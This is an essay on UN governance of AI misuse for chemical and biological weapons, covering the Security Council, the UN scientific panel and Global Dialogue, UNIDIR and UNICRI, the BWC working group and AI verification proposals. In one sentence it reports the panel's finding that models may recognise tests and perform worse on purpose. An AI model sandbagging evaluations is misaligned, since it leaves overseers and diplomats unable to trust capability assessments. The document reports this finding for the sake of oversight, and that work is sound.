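The Security Council can move quickly when its members agree. In early 2026 it condemned Iranian attacks on Gulf states less than three weeks after they began, by Bahrain's account. A short statement that Resolution 1540 also applies to people who use AI would take little drafting. Diplomacy is often said to be too slow for AI, and slowness is a real problem for detailed rules. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argued after the 2025 debate that technology was changing faster than diplomats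 could reach consensus.

Several governments would object to Council action on AI and mass-casualty weapons, for different reasons. The United States opposes global governance of AI, and Russia objects to the Council as the place for it. Either could veto a resolution or block a presidential statement. Both praised Resolution 1540 in March 2026, so they could probably agree again that terrorists must not acquire these weapons. But that would repeat what the Council decided in 2004, and both have reasons to resist adding AI.

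China supports more UN regulation but attaches conditions. In March it opposed using non-proliferation to justify the "abuse of export controls", and defended developing countries' right to technology for peaceful purposes. Pakistan warned that groups of states that coordinate export controls must not become "exclusive syndicates". Britain wanted stronger export controls and lists of sensitive goods. A text on AI that satisfied Britain might therefore look to China and Pakistan like a way to keep advanced models in Western hands. Some other members prefer the General Assembly, according to Security Council Report.

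Supporters also have little reason to push for a resolution. They would have to bargain over the wording of a draft, whereas a minister can warn about biological weapons in a speech without conceding anything to other countries. A public veto could also suggest that the Council disagrees about terrorism as well as AI. The benefit would be modest, because making these weapons is already illegal and governments must already prevent it. Countries that want rules for AI companies can pursue them elsewhere, as Britain plans to do in the G20.

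The next scheduled opportunity is the committee's review of how governments have carried out Resolution 1540, due by December 2027. In preparation, the committee asked every UN member to send updated information on its laws and controls by the end of May 2026. Governments could have included measures on AI in their replies without waiting for the Council to agree. Britain wants the review to produce clear recommendations, but the committee works by consensus, so Russia could keep AI out of the recommendations.

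## Weapons in the UN's civilian AI process

The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance are not allowed to deal with military AI. They can still examine how a terrorist might misuse a commercial model, and in July 2026 the panel listed this among unanswered research questions. But the panel gave the subject only a few sentences, and the chairs of the first Dialogue did not include weapons among the areas of agreement they reported.

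### From the advisory body to the Global Digital Compact

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts, in October 2023. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the group recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both of which the UN later created. It considered an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one yet. The proposed bodies would study and discuss AI, and the plan included no equivalent of the OPCW's inspectors.

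The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024, covers weapons and civilian AI in separate parts. In its chapter on peace and security, world leaders restated their aim of a world free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and promised to strengthen the BWC. They also agreed to keep assessing the risks of military AI. The Assembly's first resolution on military AI, reproduced in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, takes up that decision. The panel and the dialogue appear in an annex, the Global Digital Compact, whose commitments apply to the non-military domain.

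An official working on biological weapons and a colleague working on AI could each carry out their part of the Pact without reading the other's.

### How negotiators wrote the limit

Diplomats negotiated the terms for the two bodies in the summer of 2025, and the military exclusion grew firmer with each draft. The early second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only recalled that the Compact's actions were "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". The United Nations draft of 24 June stated that the resolution itself "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. By 17 July, negotiators had extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do, and the wording of that United Nations draft became final.

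The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its record. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) states that the activities of both bodies are "limited to the non-military domain" and do not refer to AI "for military purposes". This wording is in the preamble, the introductory part of the resolution, not in the numbered paragraphs that assign tasks. The resolution defines neither phrase.

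The numbered paragraphs do not mention weapons at all. They give the Dialogue seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- help for countries that lack computing power and skills;
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects;
- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governing AI;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
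- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, has the opposite limit. It "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Together, the two texts seem to divide the subject neatly into civilian and military AI.

The weapons treaties classify activities by purpose rather than by whether they are military or civilian, and they permit some activities by armed forces. An army laboratory that uses AI to develop an anthrax vaccine acts lawfully under the BWC, but its work is military, so it falls outside the panel's remit. A terrorist who uses AI to make a poison breaks the law even though no army is involved. The exclusion of military work from the UN's civilian AI process therefore gives little guidance on where chemical and biological misuse belongs.

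There were still reasons to limit the scientific panel to civilian AI. The First Committee already deals with military AI, and governments with large armed forces probably found it easier to accept a panel that would not examine their weapons. They might have forced a vote if the mandate had been broader.

### The vote on the panel's members

The agreement of August 2025 did not last. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and that the UN should not be governing AI. Michael Kratsios had made a similar argument to the Security Council five months earlier. Supporters answered that countries without their own AI experts needed an independent source of scientific information. Guterres presented the panel as a way to narrow this knowledge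 gap.

The panel's powers alone are too small to justify the American objection. Under resolution 79/325, it summarises existing research in reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It cannot make rules, inspect a laboratory or demand test results from a company. The objection is stronger if it is about where the process might lead, because the resolution also asks the next chairs of the Dialogue to seek common understandings among governments on priorities for AI governance.

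Despite the American vote, two Americans sit on the panel, the maximum for any nationality, as do two members from China, all in a personal capacity. Members must be experts in AI or related fields and cannot work for the UN, which rules out the staff of the BWC's secretariat. The panel could still ask those staff for advice, because it may consult outside experts informally.

### What the panel wrote about weapons

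The panel published its first findings less than five months after the vote, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Four short passages bear on chemical or biological weapons. In the summary, the panel warns that AI may allow "novice private actors" to do harm in several fields, including fraud, cybersecurity and biotechnology. In a discussion of cyberattacks, it mentions that models might help private actors with "the proliferation of biological or other threats". In the third and most direct passage, the panel lists "malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-State actors" among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

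There the panel says that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold for developing and deploying bioengineered agents". It also says that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which someone could deliberately start a pandemic, "remain poorly understood". The second claim is well founded, but the first is stated too confidently, particularly about deploying an agent, and the panel cites no studies for it at that point. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices did not establish it, and Bengio's other report describes the practical evidence as mixed. The passage's heading includes "chemical", but the passage contains no findings on chemistry.

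In the last of the four passages, the panel explains its mandate. It leaves out military AI and autonomous weapons because of the resolution's limit, and says that malicious use of chemical and biological technologies falls outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain". This qualification is important because the panel could have read the resolution as excluding all weapons, but it excluded only the military part and kept misuse by terrorists and other private actors on its list of open questions.

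The main text never mentions nuclear weapons, the two conventions or the OPCW. The United Nations panel's list of places where AI developers, governments and scientists already meet includes the four AI summits, standards organisations and the network of AI safety institutes, but no disarmament forum. The panel calls these venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggests a permanent UN platform as one way to improve on them.

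By comparison, the cyberattack discussion fills most of two pages and describes specific software flaws that AI models had found. The difference is partly due to what evidence is public. Once a developer has fixed a web browser flaw that a model reported, anyone can check whether the flaw was real, but researchers cannot safely publish the equivalent details about a pathogen. The panel also had little time and did not claim to cover every risk.

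Some of the panel's general findings are useful to people who work on weapons, though they were not written for that purpose. The panel found that government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share, and that models can sometimes recognise a test and may perform worse on purpose. A diplomat who hears that a model has "passed" a biological weapons evaluation should know about both findings.

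### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organisers grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four themes. The safety theme also covered compatibility between national rules.

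That second subject dominated the opening of the safety session, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. A facilitator compared AI rules to the world's different electrical plugs, which work together because people developed adapters. Costa Rica's representative proposed that countries agree on shared terminology, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report incidents before the next Dialogue. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, came closest to the subject of weapons when she asked for precautionary action on "the most severe risks". None of these opening speakers mentioned chemical or biological weapons.

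Compatible incident reports could still help counter weapons threats. If a company found that a customer had tried to use its model to plan a chemical attack, a common format would make it easier to warn companies and governments elsewhere. Somebody would have to decide whether such attempts count as AI incidents, which the Costa Rican proposal did not address.

At the opening, Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Such weapons are mainly a military matter, so he was asking for action on something the Dialogue itself may not take up.

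The chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. They saw agreement emerging on four points, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out: AI holds promise for development but also has wide-ranging effects; large gaps in computing power, data and skills persist between countries; governments must protect human rights, and children in particular; and no government or company can govern AI alone. Biological weapons were not among these points, though with so many delegations present, somebody may well have raised them over the two days.

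Consultations before the meeting help explain this. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Most other groups put safety first. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The Dialogue gave many of their governments a rare opportunity to ask for computing power and training.

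### Three cases

The table shows which bodies can take up three typical cases. The panel and the Dialogue deal with the AI, and other bodies with the weapon.

| Case | Can the panel and the Dialogue take it up? | Who has a clear mandate over the weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist asks a public chatbot for help with a toxin | Yes, as misuse of a civilian product | The 1540 Committee, which follows up on national laws |
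| A company publishes a biological design tool | Yes, for the tool and its civilian uses | The BWC's members, for any weapon made with it; nobody clearly covers the software |
| A state weapons laboratory uses AI to design a nerve agent | No | The OPCW, which is independent of the UN but works with it |

The chatbot case is the clearest, and SIPRI also treats it as a danger from civilian AI, separate from AI in weapons and military planning. A government that wanted to keep the subject out of the Dialogue could still argue that making a weapon is a "military purpose", whoever does it. The panel's reading counts against this argument, but the Dialogue does not have to follow that reading.

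The Islamic State fought battles and held territory like an army, but it was clearly a non-state actor under Resolution 1540. If a similar group used a chatbot to improve its chemical weapons today, the panel would have to decide whether a private army belongs to the "military domain", because resolution 79/325 does not settle the question.

The design tool poses a difficulty because one program can have many users. Suppose a company releases software that proposes new proteins, and a hospital, a drug company and an army's biodefence laboratory all download it. The panel can assess what the software can do, and the Dialogue lists open AI models among its subjects. It is less clear whether the panel could examine a risk that was discovered only through the army's work. A strict reading would prevent this, even if the same risk existed in the hospital's copy. The panel's phrase "to the extent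 that" suggests a more practical approach, in which the panel would study the software and leave out what the army does with it.

The BWC has the clearest role on biological weapons. Its members can discuss a design tool as a scientific development, but they have not settled whether the convention covers such software, and they have no scientific body that could test it.

The case of a state weapons laboratory seems simple, because the resolution excludes it and the treaties prohibit its work. If the laboratory makes a nerve agent, OPCW inspectors have authority over the agent regardless of the software used to develop it, but no equivalent inspectorate exists for biological weapons.

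Some state weapons programmes are not military, though. An intelligence service that uses AI to find a poison for assassinations is not part of the armed forces, and neither is a civilian institute that secretly works for it. Their work would violate the treaties, but it is not obviously "artificial intelligence for military purposes". It also falls outside the panel's list of open questions, which refers only to non-state actors. The panel could therefore leave out such programmes without claiming that its mandate excludes them, and governments would be unlikely to complain.

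### The 2027 review

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The chairs must first hold talks among governments to agree on priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Assembly may use that review to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

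South Korea's appointment is promising, given its role in the Seoul summit. Its diplomats could propose making misuse by non-state actors a priority. They would need to persuade many other governments, and the first chairs reported that views still differ on the scope of AI governance.

The panel could more easily publish a short thematic brief, which it can do on any subject within its mandate whenever it thinks one is necessary, without asking governments. It has begun to issue these briefs, and in July it named several possible subjects, including the environment, child safety, space and financial markets. Biological and chemical misuse was not among them, but the list was open-ended. A brief on such misuse could review the laboratory trials, explain how the evidence on chemistry differs from that on biology, and draw on informal advice from the OPCW and the BWC's secretariat.

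Renegotiating the limit would be riskier. A government that dislikes the panel could use the negotiation to weaken it, and others might fear that the panel would start to examine their armed forces. To remove the doubt about terrorism, governments would only need to record that misuse by non-state actors is not a "military purpose" under the resolution.

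## What UNIDIR, UNODA and UNICRI study and whom it reaches

Three older UN bodies already work on AI and weapons of mass destruction, a subject the scientific panel left off its list of possible briefs. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in Geneva, is the UN's think tank on weapons and security. The Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) is the part of the UN Secretariat that supports disarmament meetings, and it houses the Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), in Turin, studies crime and trains officials who investigate and prosecute it.

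The most direct work by UNIDIR, UNODA and UNICRI on AI and biological weapons is a series of briefings in 2025 and 2026 for delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Much of UNIDIR's other work on AI concerns armed forces, and UNICRI's best-known study of terrorists and AI came out in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released.

### What a research institute may do

UNODA's staff organise meetings, keep records and help draft the reports that governments request. Because they serve all member states, they cannot take sides when governments disagree. For example, the Implementation Support Unit for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) cannot rule on whether the treaty covers software that helps design a biological agent. A UNIDIR researcher can publish an answer to that question under her own name, but it does not bind governments.

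UNIDIR's statute protects this autonomy. The institute has offered to align its work more closely with UNODA's as part of a UN-wide efficiency drive but wants to keep its independence, according to the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). UNIDIR's trustees are the members of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, who also advise the Secretary-General.

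The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters recently spent two years considering how science might change disarmament by 2045. It heard from the head of the BWC's Support Unit, an OPCW official and Zeng Yi, the AI researcher who had briefed the Security Council in 2023. In the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025), members said they were alarmed at the idea of AI in nuclear command. In a separate paragraph on biotechnology, they warned of new biological agents and of "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The Board mapped trends and listened to specialists but did not measure what any AI system can do, so its report is evidence only of what worried its members.

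UNICRI also has more freedom than a secretariat or the experts who serve the Security Council's 1540 Committee. It runs *1540 Compass*, a journal about Resolution 1540. The *Fourth issue of 1540 Compass* (2025) covered AI and non-state actors in WMD proliferation, and how AI could help governments comply with the resolution. The journal has links to the official process, since its third issue lists a UNODA official and a former expert of the committee among its advisers.

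UNODA can publish general guidance without interpreting a treaty or criticising a government. Its *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025) is for people who build AI rather than for diplomats. It explains how, from the research stage onward, they can assess and reduce the risk that someone will divert or misuse civilian AI. Developers are the right audience for advice about chatbots and biological design tools because they decide what to release, but they have no obligation to read the handbook.

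### Who pays

UNODA draws on the UN's regular budget as well as on donors. UNIDIR depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions. Its revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025, of which the UN's regular budget supplied about 6%, mostly for the salaries of the director and the executive officer. The other money came mainly from 44 donors. UNIDIR lists these contributions, among others:

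| Contributor | Amount in 2025 (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| European Union | 2,026,287 |
| Germany | 1,966,585 |
| Switzerland | 952,639 |
| UN regular budget | 786,442 |
| South Korea | 453,400 |
| Britain | 388,085 |
| Microsoft | 250,000 |
| France | 201,266 |
| United States | 149,589 |
| Russia | 100,000 |
| China | 20,000 |

UNIDIR emphasises that all five permanent members of the Security Council support it, which is useful for an institute that wants to bring their diplomats together. Russia and the United States both voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI, yet they help fund an institute that studies the subject. But the five together gave about $860,000, less than Switzerland alone. UNIDIR also refunded almost $300,000 to the United States that year, twice what the country gave. Microsoft gave more than any permanent member except Britain.

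Donors have a large say in what UNIDIR studies. In 2025 they tied 44% of their money tightly to specific purposes and another 49% more loosely to research programmes. The remaining 7%, about $910,000, came with no conditions, but UNIDIR also uses such funds for its reserve. If the director wanted a major study of AI and chemical weapons, he would probably have to find a government to pay for it. That could be difficult soon, since UNIDIR's cautious forecast for 2027 shows a deficit of $4.2 million.

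The staff are also unevenly divided. Of 77 full-time positions in 2025, 20.5 were in the Security and Technology programme, which handles AI, and 10 were in the programme on weapons of mass destruction, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

UNICRI's projects can depend on a single sponsor. Saudi Arabia funded its study of AI and terrorism, and the US State Department paid for the relaunch of its journal in April 2024, according to UNICRI. This funding helps explain why the projects exist, but it doesn't show that the sponsors influenced the conclusions.

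### Briefings for BWC delegates

UNIDIR and the Support Unit run the BWC briefings together. UNIDIR's *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention* is meant to turn complicated technical trends into policy options for the convention's working group. Its intended users include the Friends of the Chair on Science and Technology, who help lead the group's talks on those subjects.

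UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) describes a November 2025 session on AI tools for designing molecules and engineering organisms. Speakers examined what the tools could do, how someone might misuse them and how governments were responding.

The next AI session, a 90-minute online meeting on 5 February 2026, concerned frontier models. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) lists four speakers: Friederike Grosse-Holz of the European Union's AI Office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute (an American non-profit), Brian Tse of Concordia AI (a Beijing AI safety organisation) and Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge. An official from the Support Unit moderated. They discussed how frontier AI might affect the convention and paired each problem with a practical response. They also considered how to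 reduce the danger without blocking the peaceful exchange of biology that Article X promises, a concern that several governments had raised in the General Assembly.

This session put AI safety specialists in front of the diplomats responsible for biological weapons and included both Chinese and Western speakers, which the AI summits and the First Committee had not done. None of the four speakers worked for a company that builds frontier models, so delegates could not question a developer about its own tests. Because the session was a discussion rather than a study, it could help delegates understand the dispute over how much AI helps novices but could not add evidence.

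In August 2026, UNIDIR and the Support Unit held two more events in Geneva alongside the working group's ninth session. One was about how to design a scientific advisory body for the convention. According to UNIDIR (2026), participants looked at the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Speakers thought an advisory body should record disagreements in its reports. They also said that scientists' findings influence policy only after someone has explained them to diplomats, for example in short briefs or informal talks.

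At the other event, researchers presented tools that already existed or were in development:

- RAND's Risk Index Observatory grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk, so that governments can single out the most dangerous without restricting the rest.
- VERTIC, a London group that works on verification, and King's College London borrowed a method from nuclear inspections. They mapped hypothetical routes from acquiring an agent to making a weapon, noted what an outsider could observe along the way, and found gaps in the information that BWC members currently exchange.
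- The VERIBIO project at two Hamburg universities trains AI to notice when the bacteria in an industrial process do not match the expected strain, which could mean that someone has substituted a harmful one. The researchers want to do this without exposing the company's trade secrets.
- IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, offers open-source screening for companies that make DNA to order, along with a map of the rules in different countries.

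These projects are more useful to a diplomat than general warnings about AI. RAND's index, for example, could help a government decide which design tools to examine first. AI such as the Hamburg system might also strengthen verification, but the research is at an early stage, and inspectors could use such a system only if a country let them install it.

UNIDIR also teaches a five-month course on the BWC. In 2025 it had 25 students, mostly diplomats and scientists from the global South, who spent a week in Geneva on a simulation exercise and met the working group. The class is small for a treaty with so many members, but delegates who know the convention well can better judge what a new technology means for it.

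### The conferences and the new centre

UNIDIR reaches many more people through its work on AI in security and defence. More than 500 people came to Geneva for its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in 2025, and another 6,000 followed online. Together they made up almost a third of the attendance at all 175 UNIDIR events that year. Participants could use the conference to prepare comments for the Secretary-General's report on military AI. Digital Watch's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) describes the second conference, in June 2026, as again reflecting the debate on AI in the military domain.

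The day before that conference, UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security as a permanent home for its AI work. Switzerland and Pakistan had joined the institute for a preparatory briefing, according to UNIDIR (2026). In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), director Robin Geiss argued that AI governance suffers because groups work in parallel without connecting, not from a lack of effort. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads the Security and Technology programme, said the best methods for testing AI and managing its risks often come from outside the security field. He wants the centre to bring these methods to "communities that rarely engage directly". The first research topics include biosecurity and proliferation.

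Geiss and Persi Paoli have described the problem well, but the centre has not yet bridged the divide inside UNIDIR. UNIDIR lists eight people on the centre's team, all from the Security and Technology programme and none from the programme on weapons of mass destruction. The centre includes these weapons among its stated interests, under global security, but it lists military AI first, and Geiss has said that no security issue is more urgent than military AI. Colleagues who know the BWC can still contribute to the centre's work, as they could to the briefings, which UNIDIR runs under the Science and Technology Watchtower, a project shared by all its programmes.

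Another UNIDIR project, begun in August 2025, may prove more relevant to chemical and biological misuse. It studies how AI itself spreads to people who might misuse it. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) criticizes policymakers for reducing this question to armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons. UNIDIR planned two case studies for the first phase, one on converting commercial drones for combat and one on malicious uses of open language models. In the second phase, in 2026, it would test whether export controls and other existing rules could limit the spread of AI, and then make recommendations.

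The study of open models could show what a government can still control once anyone can download them. UNIDIR did not mention chemical or biological weapons when it announced the project, so the researchers may focus on other kinds of misuse.

### UNICRI on terrorists and AI

*Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), by UNICRI and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), examines whether, or when, terrorists would start to use AI and what the world should then expect. The two organisations relied mostly on published articles, official reports and news stories, and checked their conclusions with specialists at an online meeting in February 2021.

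Of the 27 people they surveyed there, 44% thought malicious use of AI for terrorism was "very likely" and 56% "somewhat likely". The question covered any such use, including propaganda and cyberattacks. The specialists worried that AI was becoming easier to get and could multiply the number of attacks. They also thought even a failed attack could spread fear.

The study has one short section on biological weapons, which covers pathogens that would harm only certain ethnic groups, and none on chemical or nuclear weapons. UNICRI and UNCCT considered it possible in theory that someone could use machine learning on genetic data to develop such a pathogen. They added that biologists lacked the necessary knowledge and that an attacker would need advanced skills and special equipment. None of the study's three fictional scenarios involves a weapon of mass destruction.

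With these caveats, the section was reasonable for 2021, but it barely addresses today's main concern, a general-purpose model that helps someone make a known agent. The study still circulates, sometimes with the wrong date. Koithara (2025), in *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'*, presented it as a new report from May 2025. "Very likely" was the opinion of about 12 people four years earlier, in a study with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the UN's views. Readers would naturally have taken the headline as the UN's verdict on current chatbots.

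UNICRI's recent work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is mostly practical training. In July 2026 it reported on an exercise in which Ukraine practised investigating and prosecuting crimes involving such materials, and on a course about trafficking in radiological and nuclear material. It has also advised Indonesia on chemical terrorism. These skills could matter in a case involving AI, because the law bans chemicals according to their purpose, and a prosecutor might need a suspect's chatbot conversations to prove what he intended to do with an otherwise legal substance.

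### Signs of influence

UNIDIR reports specific results from its work on conventional arms. For example, its research on small, armed, uncrewed boats led to a proposal to widen the UN's register of arms transfers. For its biological weapons work in 2025, UNIDIR reports only "plaudits" from the BWC working group and its members, though the AI briefings had barely begun that year.

Citations by other organizations show some influence, but not on the question of AI-assisted weapons. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, cites a 2021 UNIDIR study of how the BWC could review new science. Its report describes a trial run of a scientific advisory body, in which participants discussed AI and biosecurity but did not try to agree on recommendations. UNIDIR therefore helped with the design of the process, not with the evidence about AI. The first footnote in the United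 Nations' 2025 survey of new technologies cites UNIDIR's Yasmin Afina, but for her work on military AI. A policy brief from the Global Center on Cooperative Security, a think tank, cites UNICRI's 2021 study.

UNIDIR also has direct access to governments. In 2025 it briefed an informal Security Council meeting on trustworthy AI, and it briefs all the UN's regional groups every quarter. It reports that these quarterly briefings covered nuclear non-proliferation, home-made weapons, cyberviolence and sexual violence in war. UNIDIR could easily add a session on AI and biological weapons, which would reach governments that cannot send a specialist to Geneva. The session's effect would be hard to trace, because delegates who learn something at a briefing can use it in negotiations without citing the source.

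## How the biological and chemical treaty bodies have taken up AI

Members of the biological and chemical weapons treaties want to know whether AI makes violations easier, for example by helping someone design a poison, and whether it can help them catch violators. Delegates mostly raise the first question as a warning. There are more concrete plans for using AI to catch violators, from the United States for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and from the OPCW's scientific advisers for chemical weapons.

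### AI in the BWC working group

The working group on strengthening the BWC has seven topics, including new science and technology, and compliance and verification. Its first session of 2025 opened on 11 August, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Its second, in December, ended in procedural deadlock. Diplomats then added a session in February 2026 by taking days from the one planned for August.

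They have since been negotiating a colour-coded draft, in which green marks text that delegations have accepted formally and yellow marks text accepted only in informal talks. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, raised AI when he opened the August 2026 session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He cited reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such abilities and governments' capacity to prevent misuse.

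That is the only mention of AI in six reports on the week. When the session opened, members had submitted one working paper, from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. AI received more attention at side events, such as UNIDIR's briefings and a simulated outbreak that UNODA ran with AI Safety Asia.

The draft's most important provision for AI would create a scientific advisory mechanism. At the trial run the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) held in Trieste in February 2024, 38 experts from 32 countries called for continuous review of AI. Under the current draft, experts would serve as individuals and report to members every year, and could form temporary groups on particular subjects. Delegations still disagree about when decisions would need consensus.

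By the end of August, 93.5% of the text was green or yellow, but even the green paragraphs lapse if members reject the whole. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the annual meeting of members on 14 to 16 December. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States resisted several passages in August. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if the group succeeds, some decisions might have to wait for the 2032 review conference, so Meyer wants the 2027 conference to be able to put them into effect immediately.

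### The American proposal

President Trump gave the Biological Weapons Convention unusual prominence in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He said the United States would lead an international effort to enforce it by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

A month later, in its statement to the First Committee, the United States (2025) invited other countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcing, verifying and implementing the convention. The earlier plan was for a single verification system. American officials did not explain what data the tools would analyse, who would operate them or what would happen if they detected something suspicious.

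South Korea praised the plan in the same committee. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also welcomed it and was preparing its own pilot to test ways of finding signs of illicit weapons work. But NTI wanted AI to be one part of a broader strategy. It also asked for better information exchanges between members, a stronger Implementation Support Unit, a regular review of new science, and an international process for assessing compliance, modelled on the reviews of countries' readiness for health emergencies.

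Little had come of the proposal six months after the speech. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI study (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), found that AI verification had not gone "beyond exploratory discussion" within the BWC. In August 2026 the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the working group's passages on verification. A government can favour AI tools and oppose a binding arrangement without contradicting itself. But if the arrangement is voluntary, a country with something to hide can decline to supply the data.

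### One detection task, step by step

A national regulator, for example, might want to know whether anyone is misusing dangerous microbes in the laboratories it oversees.

1. **Data in.** The laboratories share their digital records, which show who entered which room, how much of each material staff used, when they withdrew samples and how the equipment ran.
2. **Model output.** A machine-learning model learns what is normal for each laboratory and flags departures from it, such as a series of withdrawals that no approved project explains.
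3. **Human judgement.** An inspector reads the flagged records and asks the laboratory about them. The cause may be a new project, a broken freezer or a typing error.
4. **Consequence.** If the explanation fails, the regulator can visit the site, suspend the laboratory's licence or call the police.

Because violations are rare, even a fairly accurate model can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example with generous accuracy, 10 of 10,000 laboratories hide a weapons project, and a model catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 5% of the other laboratories. The model flags 9 violators and misses one, but it also flags about 500 compliant laboratories, so fewer than one alarm in 50 is real.

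Even a better model that wrongly flags only 1% of innocent laboratories would produce about 100 false alarms for every 9 real ones. Adding a second check as accurate as the original would help more, cutting the 509 flagged laboratories to about 33, of which 8 would be guilty. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and a laboratory doing unusual but lawful research could look suspicious in both.

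False alarms are tolerable when they are easy to resolve. A national regulator can clear up most of them with a phone call or a visit, and might also find some safety problems. Between countries, an alarm amounts to an accusation that a government has broken a treaty, and few governments would accept a system that raised 500 such alarms to find 9 violators.

### Where AI could help sooner

This is partly why Smith and colleagues focus on administrative work within countries. Drug manufacturers already use AI to detect faults and unexpected changes in production, and suppliers of laboratory software have begun to advertise similar features. It is unclear how many laboratories use them, because these systems are usually internal.

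Export control has gone further in adopting AI. Exporters of biological equipment have to check whether their products are on a government's control list, and these lists contain layers of conditions and exceptions. Smith and colleagues report that general-purpose chatbots often make mistakes on this task, both flagging uncontrolled products and missing controlled ones. Some companies and research institutes have had more success with tools that take engineers through a series of questions and refer difficult cases to a specialist. South Korea's nuclear control institute uses AI to make a first classification of large numbers of nuclear goods. Australia's defence department offers the public an AI assistant on the country's export laws, with a warning that its answers may be inaccurate or incomplete. In each case, a person still has to make the final decision.

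AI could also help prepare the voluntary annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, in which BWC members describe their laboratories, vaccine plants and biodefence work. As of mid-2025, only 60 of the convention's 189 members had reported every year since 2020, and 35 had never reported. Smith and colleagues attribute such gaps more to staff shortages than to political resistance. A language model could extract relevant facts from several ministries' files, compare them with last year's report, flag contradictions and prepare a draft for an official to correct. Governments had not yet used AI this way when the study came out.

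This would be a modest improvement, since more complete reports would give members fewer reasons for unfounded suspicion. It would do little to expose a deliberate violator, because a government that hides a weapons programme will leave it out of the report, and a model that checks for consistency cannot detect a lie repeated every year.

### Data, trust and legal authority

Verification between countries faces three larger objections, the first of which is about data. AI could search scientific papers, satellite images, genetic databases and social media for warning signs, but these sources are incomplete and easy to misread. Peaceful and hostile research can also look the same. Companies and government laboratories hold better evidence, but they have commercial or military secrets to protect.

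The data problem has partial solutions. Cryptographic methods can let people compare records without revealing everything in them, and a shared digital ledger can show whether somebody altered a record later. But Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a ledger does not prevent someone from submitting a false export document. The data problem is therefore most serious for secret state programmes, which verification is supposed to find.

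The second problem is trust. If an American system flagged a laboratory in Russia or Iran, the government there would want to know who had chosen the data and whether the designers had biased the model against its country. Smith and colleagues warn that AI could deepen disagreements unless countries first agree on standards for selecting data and checking models. Poorer countries may also lack the computing power and expertise to examine a system used to judge them, which gives them another reason to doubt it.

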